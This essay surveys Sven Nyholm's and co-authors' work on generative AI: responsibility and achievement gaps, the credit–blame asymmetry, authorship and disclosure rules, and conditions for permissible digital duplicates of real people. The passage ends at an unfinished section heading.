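# Sven Nyholm on generative AI: credit, blame and digital duplicates

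## Responsibility gaps and achievement gaps in Nyholm's work

The philosopher Sven Nyholm is Professor of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich and heads a research group at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). According to MCML's *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, his first three books dealt with Kantian ethics, human–robot interaction and the ethics of technology. His fourth, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is an introduction whose topics include moral responsibility, meaning in life, authorship and AI imitations of living or dead people.

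Two claims stand out in Nyholm's co-authored work on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or music on request. The first is that people who use such systems can be fully to blame for bad results yet earn little credit for good ones. It comes from *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023). Nyholm and the legal scholar John Danaher, of the University of Galway, are third and fourth of its fourteen authors, and Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp were the corresponding authors. The claim builds on earlier work by Danaher and Nyholm about what counts as an achievement. The second claim is that AI copies of real people are permissible under certain conditions, as Danaher and Nyholm think. In papers they wrote together, they propose those conditions and consider whether copying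 makes a person less scarce.

Most of the examples involve a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text, and it then produces new text in reply to a prompt, which is the user's question or instruction. In early 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues described LLMs as predictors of statistical patterns in language that cannot assess the quality of the information they use. Models have become far more capable since, but the argument about credit does not depend on that description, because a better model leaves its user with less to do. A personalised model is an LLM with further training (fine-tuning) on one person's own writing or other data. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) studied a version trained further on work that the same person had produced without AI. The user of a personalised model has therefore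 contributed to the output before writing a prompt, and may have a better claim to credit for it.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap exists when it is unclear or indeterminate who, if anyone, is responsible for what an AI system produces. The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully foresee what it will do, its operators often cannot either, and there is no point in punishing the machine. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour for reasons that nobody could have anticipated, the patient may be seriously harmed without anyone deserving blame.

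Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this a negative responsibility gap. A positive gap arises when the output is good and it is unclear who, if anyone, can take the credit. They admit that the labels simplify, since one text may help some people and harm others, and its value can depend on how someone uses it.

Some writers deny that these gaps exist. They argue that existing moral and legal standards already hold people responsible for the output, namely those who designed, controlled or used the system. A firm that sells a diagnostic system without testing it properly is at fault by ordinary standards, however hard the system is to understand. A survey chapter, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, groups these sceptics with writers who accept that gaps exist but see little reason for concern. It divides the writers who are concerned into optimists, who hope to fill the gaps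 by technical means, human-centred means or both, and pessimists, who doubt that anyone can.

On some questions, Nyholm's views have been close to the sceptics'. In 2018 he argued that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than on their own, which leaves less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists feared. A 2023 paper on opaque medical AI by B. H. Lang, Nyholm and J. Blumenthal-Barby offers "shared responsibilization" as a solution. Nyholm is warier of software that acts on its user's behalf. He and S. Milano warn in the title of a 2024 paper that advanced assistants of this kind may be ethically and legally unworkable.

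Tracing an outcome back to someone who should have prevented it can settle who is to blame. Tracing is much less useful for assigning credit, because the engineer or user responsible for a good outcome may have done nothing admirable. Explaining what their contribution lacked requires an account of achievement.

### From achievement to the achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm gave such an account in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, with factories, warehouses and taxi apps in view. They drew on Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement and on work about praiseworthiness by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt. An achievement, as they define it, is an outcome of coordinated human activity that one can link to the efforts of individual people. Its size depends on four variables:

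- the value of the output, where a neutral result such as a win at Go can still count but a more valuable one counts for more;
- the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and not a matter of luck;
- the cost of the person's commitment in effort, time, attention and stress;
- the voluntariness of what the person did.

A lottery winner caused the win by buying a ticket but did not achieve it, because the rest was luck. Cost is harder to assess. An amateur may struggle more in a marathon than a professional, who has instead put in years of training. Great effort is not strictly necessary either. If Mozart composed an opera more easily than a lesser composer would have, the opera may be no less of an achievement, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. Even voluntariness has exceptions, since an amateur who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has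 still done something remarkable. Danaher and Nyholm therefore propose judging the four variables together.

Nyholm was stricter about achievement in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, an interview that Big Think had published by early March 2026. He said that genuine achievement involves difficulty and sacrifice. It also requires competence, which means that people must bring about the outcome through skills they actually have.

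A worker who is completely replaced by a machine can no longer achieve anything in that job. Danaher and Nyholm spend more time on people who keep their jobs and work with machines. Some supervise, like engineers who design a car for robots to build. Others maintain the machines or follow instructions that machines generate, like a warehouse picker who follows a route planned by an algorithm.

Maintenance and order-following lower the value of what the human worker does. Danaher and Nyholm compare maintenance staff to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not play in it. Automation also reduces the cost of commitment, since people usually install it to save effort, and it weakens the causal link between the worker and the product. Supervisors keep the strongest claim to achievement, but even theirs is weaker if the machine has learned for itself. The designers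 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, did not work out its moves and found some of them surprising. Three of the four variables therefore fall, while voluntariness stays roughly the same. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap, a good outcome produced with AI that no human can claim as an achievement, and class it as a kind of positive responsibility gap.

Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that technology adds burdens as well as removing them. An Uber driver no longer has to look for customers or plan the route, but may have to drive longer for a decent wage and work harder to please passengers. They reply that extra burdens do not make an achievement greater if they are arbitrary or counterproductive, and that hard work on a less valuable task can still amount to a net loss. This seems right about the driver but is less convincing for a worker whom automation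 frees for more demanding work. Their case there depends on a prediction that most workers will not move into such work.

In his reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the talk of gaps much less worrying, because it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. The parallel with blame is loose, since the victim of an unexplained harm has a claim to an answer, whereas a good outcome that nobody achieved need not leave anyone with a complaint.

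In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter finds a different ambiguity. The thesis can be read weakly, as the claim that automation may create achievement gaps, or strongly, as the claim that it reduces opportunities for achievement overall. The argument from the four variables supports the weak reading well. Supporting the strong reading would also require counting the opportunities that automation creates, which Danaher and Nyholm do not attempt.

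Danaher and Nyholm suggest ways to limit the damage. Employers could build up other goods of work, such as community, mastery and autonomy, or keep a place for the human touch, as in a furniture factory where workers carve their own designs into machine-made tables. People could also take more pride in what their team achieves, or look for achievement outside paid work. Danaher and Nyholm have doubts about these suggestions, because good morale does little to make up for a job stapling paper, and automation may open the same gaps in hobbies and the arts.

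### The man who placed the stones

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the program's stones. Nyholm discusses this employee in his 2026 book, as Big Think recounts. The man did not understand AlphaGo's strategies, did not need to be a skilled player and perhaps did not fully grasp the rules. Nobody thought of him as the new champion, but it is hard to say who else won. The engineers were not playing, and although people admire AlphaGo as a piece of engineering, Nyholm thinks we reserve the categories of effort, skill and authorship for people. Possibly no one won, at least in the sense that Lee had won his titles.

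This description fits the real man, Aja Huang, badly. He was a strong amateur player who had earlier written a championship-winning Go program, and he belonged to the team that built AlphaGo. He therefore shares in the achievement of building it. The example still works, because his share comes from his research and not from moving the stones, which almost anyone could have done. Nyholm worries that more and more people will hold jobs of this sort, carrying out tasks while the intelligence behind them comes from elsewhere.

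Nyholm makes a related point by altering a thought experiment from 1980, in which the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. To people outside, the man seems to know the language, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer program could likewise manipulate symbols without grasping their meaning. Nyholm replaces the rulebook with a chatbot, so the man feeds in each message and passes back the reply. He uses this version to make a point about people who use such machines without reflection. His point does not depend on Searle's conclusion, because the man would deserve no praise for his apparent command of Chinese even if the chatbot understood it perfectly.

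In 2023, the artist Boris Eldagsen won a prize in the Sony World Photography competition with *The Electrician*, a picture of two women in the style of an old print. He declined the award and disclosed that he had made the image with AI. He said that people who rely on image generators deserve no credit as photographers, and suggested calling them "promptographers". Nyholm thinks a new label does not solve the problem, although someone who writes many prompts and selects among the results may show real judgement. When we praise a work, we usually want to know whether its maker has the skills it seems to display, and we cannot tell whether someone can write poetry from a poem they ordered from an LLM and signed.

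Readers have long tolerated politicians who deliver other people's speeches and novelists who use ghostwriters. In those cases the credit goes to another person. If an LLM replaces the ghostwriter, Nyholm says, there may be no one who deserves the credit. In a keynote lecture, *Generative AI's Gappiness*, Nyholm (2023) had already asked whether such texts are best considered authorless. He is now writing a short book on AI and authorship. In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, he summarized its thesis as the less you do and the more AI does, the weaker your claim to be the author. On this view authorship comes in degrees, but the AI does not gain the authorship the human loses, because Nyholm thinks it makes no sense to regard an AI as an author. One of his reasons is that a single chat may run on computers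 in several cities, which makes it hard to identify any one thing as the co-author.

Eldagsen's candour also went against his own interest. Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, argues that philosophers who study responsibility gaps must attend to two kinds of asymmetry between praise and blame. The criteria for deserving them differ, and so do people's motives and incentives. Most of us want to be praised and not blamed, so a user of AI has reason to play down the machine's part in a success and play up its part in a failure. A positive gap may therefore be hard to see from outside, since somebody will usually claim the credit.

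### Which tasks to hand over

Nyholm treats the achievement gap as a special case of a wider "meaning gap", which opens when people outsource activities they used to find meaningful and nothing equivalent takes their place. He explains the loss using a distinction from the political theorist Rob Goodman. Outcome goods are finished results, such as a text, a painting or a research finding. Process goods lie in the activity itself, such as writing, painting or struggling with a problem. AI can supply outcome goods in quantity while the process goods disappear. Nyholm told Big Think about an Anthropic advertisement that promised a finished paper in a day, from brainstorming in the morning to polishing in the afternoon. He objected that this schedule leaves no time for getting lost, and that many ideas come from looking for one thing and finding another.

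The concern about skill has some experimental support. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report randomised controlled trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but those who lost it after about ten minutes then did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. They suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. The effect followed a single brief session, and whether it builds up over years of use is still conjecture. The trials don't address who deserves credit, but they provide some evidence that relying on AI can weaken the competence and persistence that later achievements would require.

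An obvious reply is that much work is drudgery, and that if AI takes over the meaningless tasks and leaves people the meaningful ones, their lives will have more meaning and perhaps more achievements. Nyholm accepts this. He thinks AI's effect on meaning depends on which tasks people hand over, whether those tasks were meaningful to them, and what other activities remain. But he doubts that people left to themselves will hand over only the meaningless tasks. Companies design AI to take over whatever is effortful, and many effortful activities, such as learning a skill or keeping up a deep relationship, are among the most meaningful things people do. Nyholm wants individuals to look for a "sweet spot" in their own use of AI, but he also says the problem is too large for individuals alone and calls for public policy.

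## The credit–blame asymmetry

Someone who publishes an LLM's text may have achieved very little and can still do a lot of harm with it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues built their 2023 article, a peer-reviewed Comment, on this difference. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome through recklessness or negligence, without having intended it.
2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person must make an effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.
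3. Someone who produces a text with an LLM may need to do none of these things, but still has a duty to take care over how they use it.
4. The same user may therefore be fully to blame for a bad text and deserve little credit for a good one.

Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot for a leaflet about common medicines, glances at the result and prints it. The worker is to blame if the leaflet gives a dangerous dose, because a careful person would have checked it. If the leaflet is accurate and helps people, the worker has done something useful but has hardly earned praise as a medical writer.

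The first two steps don't depend on AI. Drivers are to blame if they hit a cyclist while looking at a phone, but they earn no praise for getting home without hitting anyone. Only the third step involves AI. In the published version, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" but doesn't change the standards for blame. This is slightly misleading, because effort, talent and sacrifice were already the standard for credit. Users can now get a finished text without meeting that standard, so they have to contribute something more to deserve credit.

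People can earn credit for AI-generated text in many ways. Someone who works on prompts for a week, throws away forty drafts and rewrites the next one has made an effort. An experienced editor who sees at once which of ten drafts is any good has shown talent, with hardly any effort. Credit also comes in degrees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who put little effort into a text deserve limited credit for it. They suggest learning from the ethics of human enhancement, where philosophers ask how much credit athletes deserve for performances that technology made easier.

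Blame has conditions too. A user who checks every claim against good sources but misses an error that no reasonable person would have caught may deserve no blame. People must always take reasonable care, but how much checking that requires depends on the tool. Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked for extra care with generated text because the models of 2023 made so many mistakes. A more reliable model may need less checking.

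The word "entails" in the article's title is therefore too strong. The argument supports a claim about users who contribute little and check carelessly, but many users contribute more and check carefully. The article's text makes only the weaker claims that society "might be justified" in holding people accountable and that they "may deserve less credit".

Later writers have tended to adopt the asymmetry. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, calls the argument influential and concludes that, if it is right, people who rely more on AI expose themselves to more blame and can expect less praise. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) accepts the asymmetry and describes users as "losing on both sides", but for a different reason: the public and institutions give the AI system part of the credit. That could happen even to a user who did most of the work and deserved most of the credit.

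Three of the argument's own authors, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, give some reason to doubt it in a 2025 paper with Hurshman, which Klenk cites. The paper compares the user of an LLM to a senior author. In many sciences, senior authors guide a project and vouch for the result without writing it. If they deserve credit for that, a person who guides an LLM closely and stands behind its output might too. A sceptic could reply that senior authors already get more credit than they deserve.

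### Authorship, disclosure and copyright

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends four criteria for authorship. An author must contribute to the design of the research or to the analysis or interpretation of its data, draft the manuscript or review it critically, approve the version for publication, and accept accountability for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work.

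Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought that an LLM could arguably meet the first two criteria. A user could also prompt it to state its approval, but approval is meant to make researchers answerable for their work. An LLM fails the accountability criterion altogether. A careless user can approve a paper and answer for it, but may not have designed the research, written the text or reviewed it critically. Applying the criteria strictly would then leave the paper with no author, even though there is someone to blame for its mistakes.

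By 2023, several articles had listed ChatGPT as an author, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked journals to state whether they allowed this. *Nature* and *Science* had already ruled it out. *Navigating the new frontier*, a 2026 review about stroke care, reports that the ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics both bar AI tools from authorship. Human authors must disclose their use of AI where a journal requires it, and they keep full responsibility for any text that AI drafted. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices*, reports that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* ban AI authors and require disclosure of AI use. As these reviews describe them, the rules assign responsibility for a paper but do not reduce the credit given to an author whose draft came from an LLM.

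Disclosure would at least let readers judge that for themselves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed that every submission state whether, how and why its authors used an LLM, with the prompts and the generated text in an appendix. An LLM would be acknowledged as a human would be for the same contribution. Help with a title or with shortening a few sentences would not need a mention. They followed their own proposal, disclosing that they had taken some themes from a brainstorming document produced by ChatGPT and then drafted the article themselves.

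*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contains a detailed statement of this kind. The research team used several models to help with programming, proofread, criticise the research design and draw comics for two of the scenarios. A model from a different company reviewed each output, then at least one human reviewed and revised it and took full responsibility. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* is stricter and urges researchers never to paste AI text into work for the public, though they may rewrite it entirely. Rewriting the text takes effort but does not make the ideas the researcher's own.

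If the asymmetry is real, users who admit to using AI lose credit and get no protection from blame. Earp and colleagues note that this could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they do.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that a user's claim to copyright depends on how much labour or creativity the user contributed. If the contribution falls below a threshold, the work has no author. They find the question most interesting when the user has adapted the model, for example by fine-tuning it, and suggest that lawmakers explore a new category of "contributorship". A legal threshold is cruder than moral credit, which comes in degrees.

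### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the LLM Claude, released a paper signed by Claude that solved the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research") that the paper is five pages long and that its proof passed a machine check.

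According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal Claude model gets the credit for the paper and the formal proof, while Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The researchers deserve credit for that work, as do the people who built the model for building it and the mathematician Cătălin Badea for publishing a step-by-step explanation of the construction. But no human seems to have earned the credit for finding the counterexample. If the paper had been wrong, Anthropic would have had to answer for releasing it.

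So far the case fits the 2023 argument, but it also shows that AI and other software can reduce the effort that care takes. The formal proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Go Check Yourself replayed the proof with three separate checking programs, and it passed all three. People still had to make sure that the computer had checked the right theorem. Similar counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class, have existed since the 1980s, so Go Check Yourself confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces.

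Claude's signature accurately shows readers where the idea came from, but a journal that follows the ICMJE could not publish the paper with Claude as its author. According to *What Makes Creation Human?*, authors must be able to defend a work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. Claude can now do some of this, so the reason for excluding it is a little narrower than it was in 2023. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its post about an earlier result with a new version of the paper, which Claude had revised, and published Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result. But people still bear the consequences if the paper is wrong.

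In the August case, Anthropic says the model was sceptical of its own finding and reached it after "some encouraging prompts". Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, so readers can judge what the prompts contributed.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge described his part very differently when he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, so he too had to rely on Lean to check it. How much credit he deserves depends on what he contributed to the search, which can't be judged from the wording of an announcement. OpenAI's announcement in September that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem also led to a dispute about credit.

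### What people in four countries thought

Earp and colleagues tested whether the public assigns credit and blame as the argument predicts. Between July and September 2023 they ran the same preregistered experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. The final sample of 1,802 people was nationally representative in age and gender.

Each participant read one of six short stories about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin writes the post by hand with information from the internet, uses a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turns out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

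Blame for the harmful post was higher than credit for the useful one in every condition, including the one without AI. This fits the older asymmetry between blame and credit and says little about AI. The comparison is also doubtful in itself, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, because 60 points of credit and 60 points of blame may not mean the same thing. Better evidence about AI comes from comparing each kind of rating with the same rating when Robin used no AI:

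| Change in points from no AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard LLM | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 (n.s.) | −7.2 (n.s.) | −6.7 (n.s.) |
| Blame, standard LLM | +11.4 | +5.5 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Singapore is missing because of a programming error. Participants in the conditions without AI saw information about LLMs before they gave their ratings, so Earp and colleagues excluded them.

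For a standard LLM, the results support the asymmetry fairly well. Credit fell in all three countries, while blame stayed about the same in two and rose in the UK. Nobody had predicted this rise, and it suggests that some people consider it careless to use AI at all. One American participant expressed the more common view, saying, "It doesn't matter how it was created."

Personalisation restored much of the lost credit. Robin got 14.3 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one in the UK, and 17.6 more in both the US and Singapore. The difference in China was only 5.1 points and not significant. Earp and colleagues conclude that Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as without AI, but a non-significant difference is not evidence that two ratings are equal. Credit was lower with the personalised model in all three countries, and the Chinese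 result only just missed significance (p = 0.058). With about 70 to 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of several points. The same caution applies to blame in the US.

Robin was careless in every version of the story, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a user who edits heavily and checks the facts. Participants also rated only Robin, who might have received less blame if they could have blamed someone or something else. When *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* let mock jurors assign fault to the AI system, many did, and when the experimenters removed that option, the blame often moved to the user or even the victim. But people do hold users responsible even when they could blame others. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) criticised human users for not understanding the limits of an AI system, although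 some blamed its developers instead.

### Does past work earn credit for new text?

Participants often justified the extra credit for the personalised model by pointing to Robin's earlier work. Some of the researchers had already tried such models on themselves. In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early LLM, on the published work of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, making one model for each of them and a fourth for all three together. The models' outputs varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, but many were better, and the paper presents the models as a possible form of academic enhancement.

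Nyholm disputed that description in a commentary, *Is Academic Enhancement Possible by Means of Generative AI-Based Digital Twins?* (2023). He set aside the mistakes the models make and imagined one that worked perfectly. The reply to the commentaries, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, quotes his conclusion that such a model's output would be like that of "a form of academic clone", and that the researcher could not take credit for it as their own enhanced work.

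He supports this with several cases. While the philosopher Saul Kripke was alive, other scholars wrote in his style, and nobody would say they had enhanced Kripke's work. Nyholm also imagines a scholar who has become too impaired to write and secretly relies on a personalised model for everything. If other people go on using the model after the scholar dies, its new papers do not seem to enhance the dead scholar's work, and it is hard to see why the papers it produced earlier would have done so. In the last case, experts on a researcher's past work produce new ideas and texts, which the researcher edits slightly and signs. Nyholm thinks this would be co-authored work at best, with most of the credit going to the experts.

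The reply points out that the last case is close to normal practice in biomedical research, where the head of a laboratory signs papers that junior colleagues wrote. Renaissance painters took sole credit for pictures that their assistants had helped to paint. A model, unlike a junior colleague, is not wronged if someone else takes the credit. But a scholar who signs a model's papers may still be unfair to a rival for the same job who wrote all of their own. The reply concludes that credit should be proportional to the person's contribution to the new text, which is close to Nyholm's view. It makes an exception for scholars with impairments, who could claim credit even if the model did most of the work. Its reasons are fairness and inclusion, which support letting someone claim credit whether or not they have earned it in the ordinary sense.

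John McMillan, another co-author of the 2023 article, is more willing than Nyholm to give credit. He considers future stories generated in the style of the Argentinian writer Jorge Luis Borges. McMillan thinks that if Borges had trained the model himself and wanted it to continue after his death, the causal link between him and the stories might be strong enough to make them his.

McMillan's view has some appeal because we give people credit for the results of earlier effort. A marathon runner gets credit for years of training but still has to run the race, whereas a personalised model can produce a paper while the scholar is asleep. According to the reply, it would be less problematic for Nyholm to claim a paper from a model trained on his work than for the reply's own authors to do so. Suppose he and they type the same prompt and get the same text. His better claim could come only from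 his past work, which contributed equally to both copies, so he would also have some claim to their copy, even if he had never seen it. That seems more like the credit a teacher gets for a pupil's work than an author's credit.

Earp and colleagues suggest that users may find it easier to claim authorship and intellectual property rights over what a personalised model produces. Their experiment shows that many people are willing to give such users more credit, but it cannot show that the users deserve it. Participants may have assumed that the useful post mostly repeated Robin's own ideas. One wrote that it was "Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on". If the post did mostly repeat Robin's ideas, Robin had already earned the credit for them by having them. If the ideas in the post were new, Robin's earlier writing explains much less about where they came from.

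## Digital duplicates and when they are permissible

The personalised models that Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu made from their own publications are early examples of digital duplicates. In 2024 Danaher and Nyholm defined these as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people" and proposed conditions under which people may make and use them.

A duplicate is partial because it recreates only some of a person's attributes. A chatbot trained on a philosopher's books imitates how the philosopher thinks and writes. Other duplicates imitate a face, body or voice, like the digital versions of ABBA that perform in London. A duplicate is semi-autonomous if it can act without anyone controlling it directly. A video-game character that the player controls completely is therefore not a duplicate, even if it looks exactly like the player. Danaher and Nyholm apply this part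 of the definition loosely, since they count the ABBA figures as duplicates even though the figures repeat a fixed show.

The duplicate must also represent a real person, so an AI version of Paul McCartney qualifies but an invented AI pop star does not. *AI Automatons* (2025) notes that characters nobody could match to a real person or group are less likely to raise concerns about impersonation.

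Two older terms overlap with "digital duplicate." "Avatar" covers any digital stand-in, including one that looks nothing like its user. "Digital twin" comes from engineering, where a virtual model tracks a machine through a continuous stream of data. In medicine it usually means a computational model of a patient's biological systems, as The Hastings Center's *Your Digital Twin Could Save You—or Expose You* explains. Danaher and Nyholm treat digital twins as a sub-type of duplicate. That classification suits a model that predicts which treatment a patient would choose, but it hardly suits a model of the patient's heart.

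Most of the benefits of digital duplicates come from making more of a person available. A professor's duplicate could tutor students at three in the morning, and a dying author's could finish a book. Some benefits depend on a close link between the duplicate and the original person, so a social media star who wants to enjoy the company of followers gains nothing from conversations that only a chatbot has with them. Other benefits depend on separation, as when someone sends a duplicate to a boring meeting to avoid attending.

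Digital duplicates can harm the person copied or other people. An employer could dismiss a worker and keep using their duplicate. Fraudsters could use a duplicate to pose as someone's friend, and a poor copy could mislead people about what the original person thinks. Danaher and Nyholm also list responsibility gaps, the credit–blame asymmetry and damage to the value of individuality.

### The five conditions

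According to Danaher and Nyholm's permissibility principle, it is permissible to make and use a digital duplicate if:

1. the original has given informed consent and continues to give it;
2. the duplicate does at least some minimal good;
3. people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
4. there is appropriate mitigation of the risks;
5. there is no reason to think that the situation requires the original's real presence.

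They call the principle "minimally viable", a phrase from product development, because they want most people to be able to accept it, whatever their moral theory.

Consent gives people control over the use of their identity and makes theft and fraud less likely. People need to know who is copying them and why. They should also be able to try the duplicate and veto it before anyone else uses it. They can withdraw their consent later, and any change of use requires new consent.

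Suppose an employee makes a digital duplicate of their boss at home, just to shout at it. Danaher and Nyholm argue that this differs from throwing darts at a picture of the boss, which is permissible. They say that the duplicate may not stay private, that making it takes more personal data, and that recreating someone's identity is different in kind from putting up a picture. The first two replies depend on the details, since the employee could use only the boss's public speeches and keep the duplicate on a computer with no internet connection.

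*"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) explains the difference in kind more fully, using *Star Trek* episodes about simulated colleagues. A duplicate responds, so its user can have something like a relationship with the boss without the boss taking part. The article proposes a right not to be simulated, based mainly on a person's autonomy and authority. This right does not require proof of later harm. It would presumably also cover a chatbot of a former partner, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, treats as a grey area.

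People can consent to a duplicate made after their death only while they are alive. Danaher and Nyholm assume that people keep some interest in how others use their likeness after they die, and that this interest fades. They suggest a waiting period like that of copyright, which typically lasts about 70 years after death, but do not commit to that figure. They also allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician. After the waiting period, they consider anyone "fair game". It would then be permissible even to make a duplicate of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny, although a virtuous person would prefer not to.

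Copyright is a doubtful guide here because it largely protects income, and a person's interest in not having words put into their mouth may not fade at the same rate. Anne Frank had been dead for more than 70 years when a school chatbot of her avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and talked about learning from the past instead, but that did not make it any less offensive. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes the outrage it caused.

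The requirement of positive value is easy to meet. Even a duplicate that only amuses its owner satisfies it. Danaher and Nyholm intend it to exclude only pointless or malicious uses. A fraudster's profits do not count, because people must be able to endorse the value from an objective standpoint. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think the requirement may be too weak, given the environmental costs of AI and the poor conditions of many data workers. In sensitive cases they would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Danaher and Nyholm also want the benefits to outweigh the costs, but they rely on the mitigation condition to help ensure this.

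Transparency makes people harder to manipulate. If a duplicate of your doctor tells you that you have cancer, you need to know that it is not the doctor, whether this makes you trust it less or more. A duplicate may also confuse the person it copies. Someone with dementia might not understand that they are talking to a copy of themselves, and in that case Danaher and Nyholm would prevent them from using it.

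Dementia also makes it difficult to keep consent up to date. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (2026) discusses chatbots that imitate a living person as they were before an illness, for use by someone who cares for them. The original may have agreed while well but can no longer reconsider. The article proposes that both people consent, with a surrogate for the original if necessary, and that someone reassess the consent periodically. Danaher and Nyholm's condition of continuing consent needs a provision like this.

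Danaher and Nyholm cite Article 52 of the EU's AI Act in support of transparency, but that number comes from a draft. The transparency duty is now in Article 50 and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed only some of the obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that companies with older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

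Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This provides much of the transparency Danaher and Nyholm want, but it doesn't require the consent they also call for. A company could therefore comply while running a duplicate of someone who never agreed to it, though doing so might break other laws.

The condition about real presence applies when, for example, a busy person sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening. The spouse has someone to talk to, but wanted their partner to listen. Danaher and Nyholm consider this the easiest condition to meet, because people only have to refrain from using duplicates in such situations. It is harder to agree on which situations these are. A student may want to speak to the real teacher when the teacher thinks a duplicate will do. Customs also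 differ. Many people would find it disrespectful to pay someone to mourn at a parent's funeral, but in ancient Rome this showed respect, and in Taiwan it still does.

Danaher and Nyholm suspect that mitigation is the hardest condition to satisfy. They contrast digital duplicates with an imagined biological copy of a person, which could be in only one place at a time and which someone could lock in a room. Digital duplicates are easy to copy and hard to destroy. They could spread as pirated music did once people could share it as files, when piracy became almost impossible to stop, and their makers could lose control of them even if the duplicates were not very intelligent.

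Danaher and Nyholm think that, by default, whoever has most control over a duplicate should be responsible for reducing the risks. Sometimes the responsibility should instead fall on whoever benefits most or can best afford the cost, such as an employer who asks staff to use duplicates of themselves. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes the risks as significant and hard to mitigate appropriately. According to the notes to an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he declined to duplicate himself.

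The comparison with music works best for duplicates that people can download. A company that keeps a duplicate on its own servers can switch it off, provided nobody has stolen a copy. But if the original person's writing or recordings are public, someone else can use them to make another duplicate. A famous author may therefore already face much of this risk, and making an authorised duplicate may not add much to it.

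### DigiDan and "counterfeit people"

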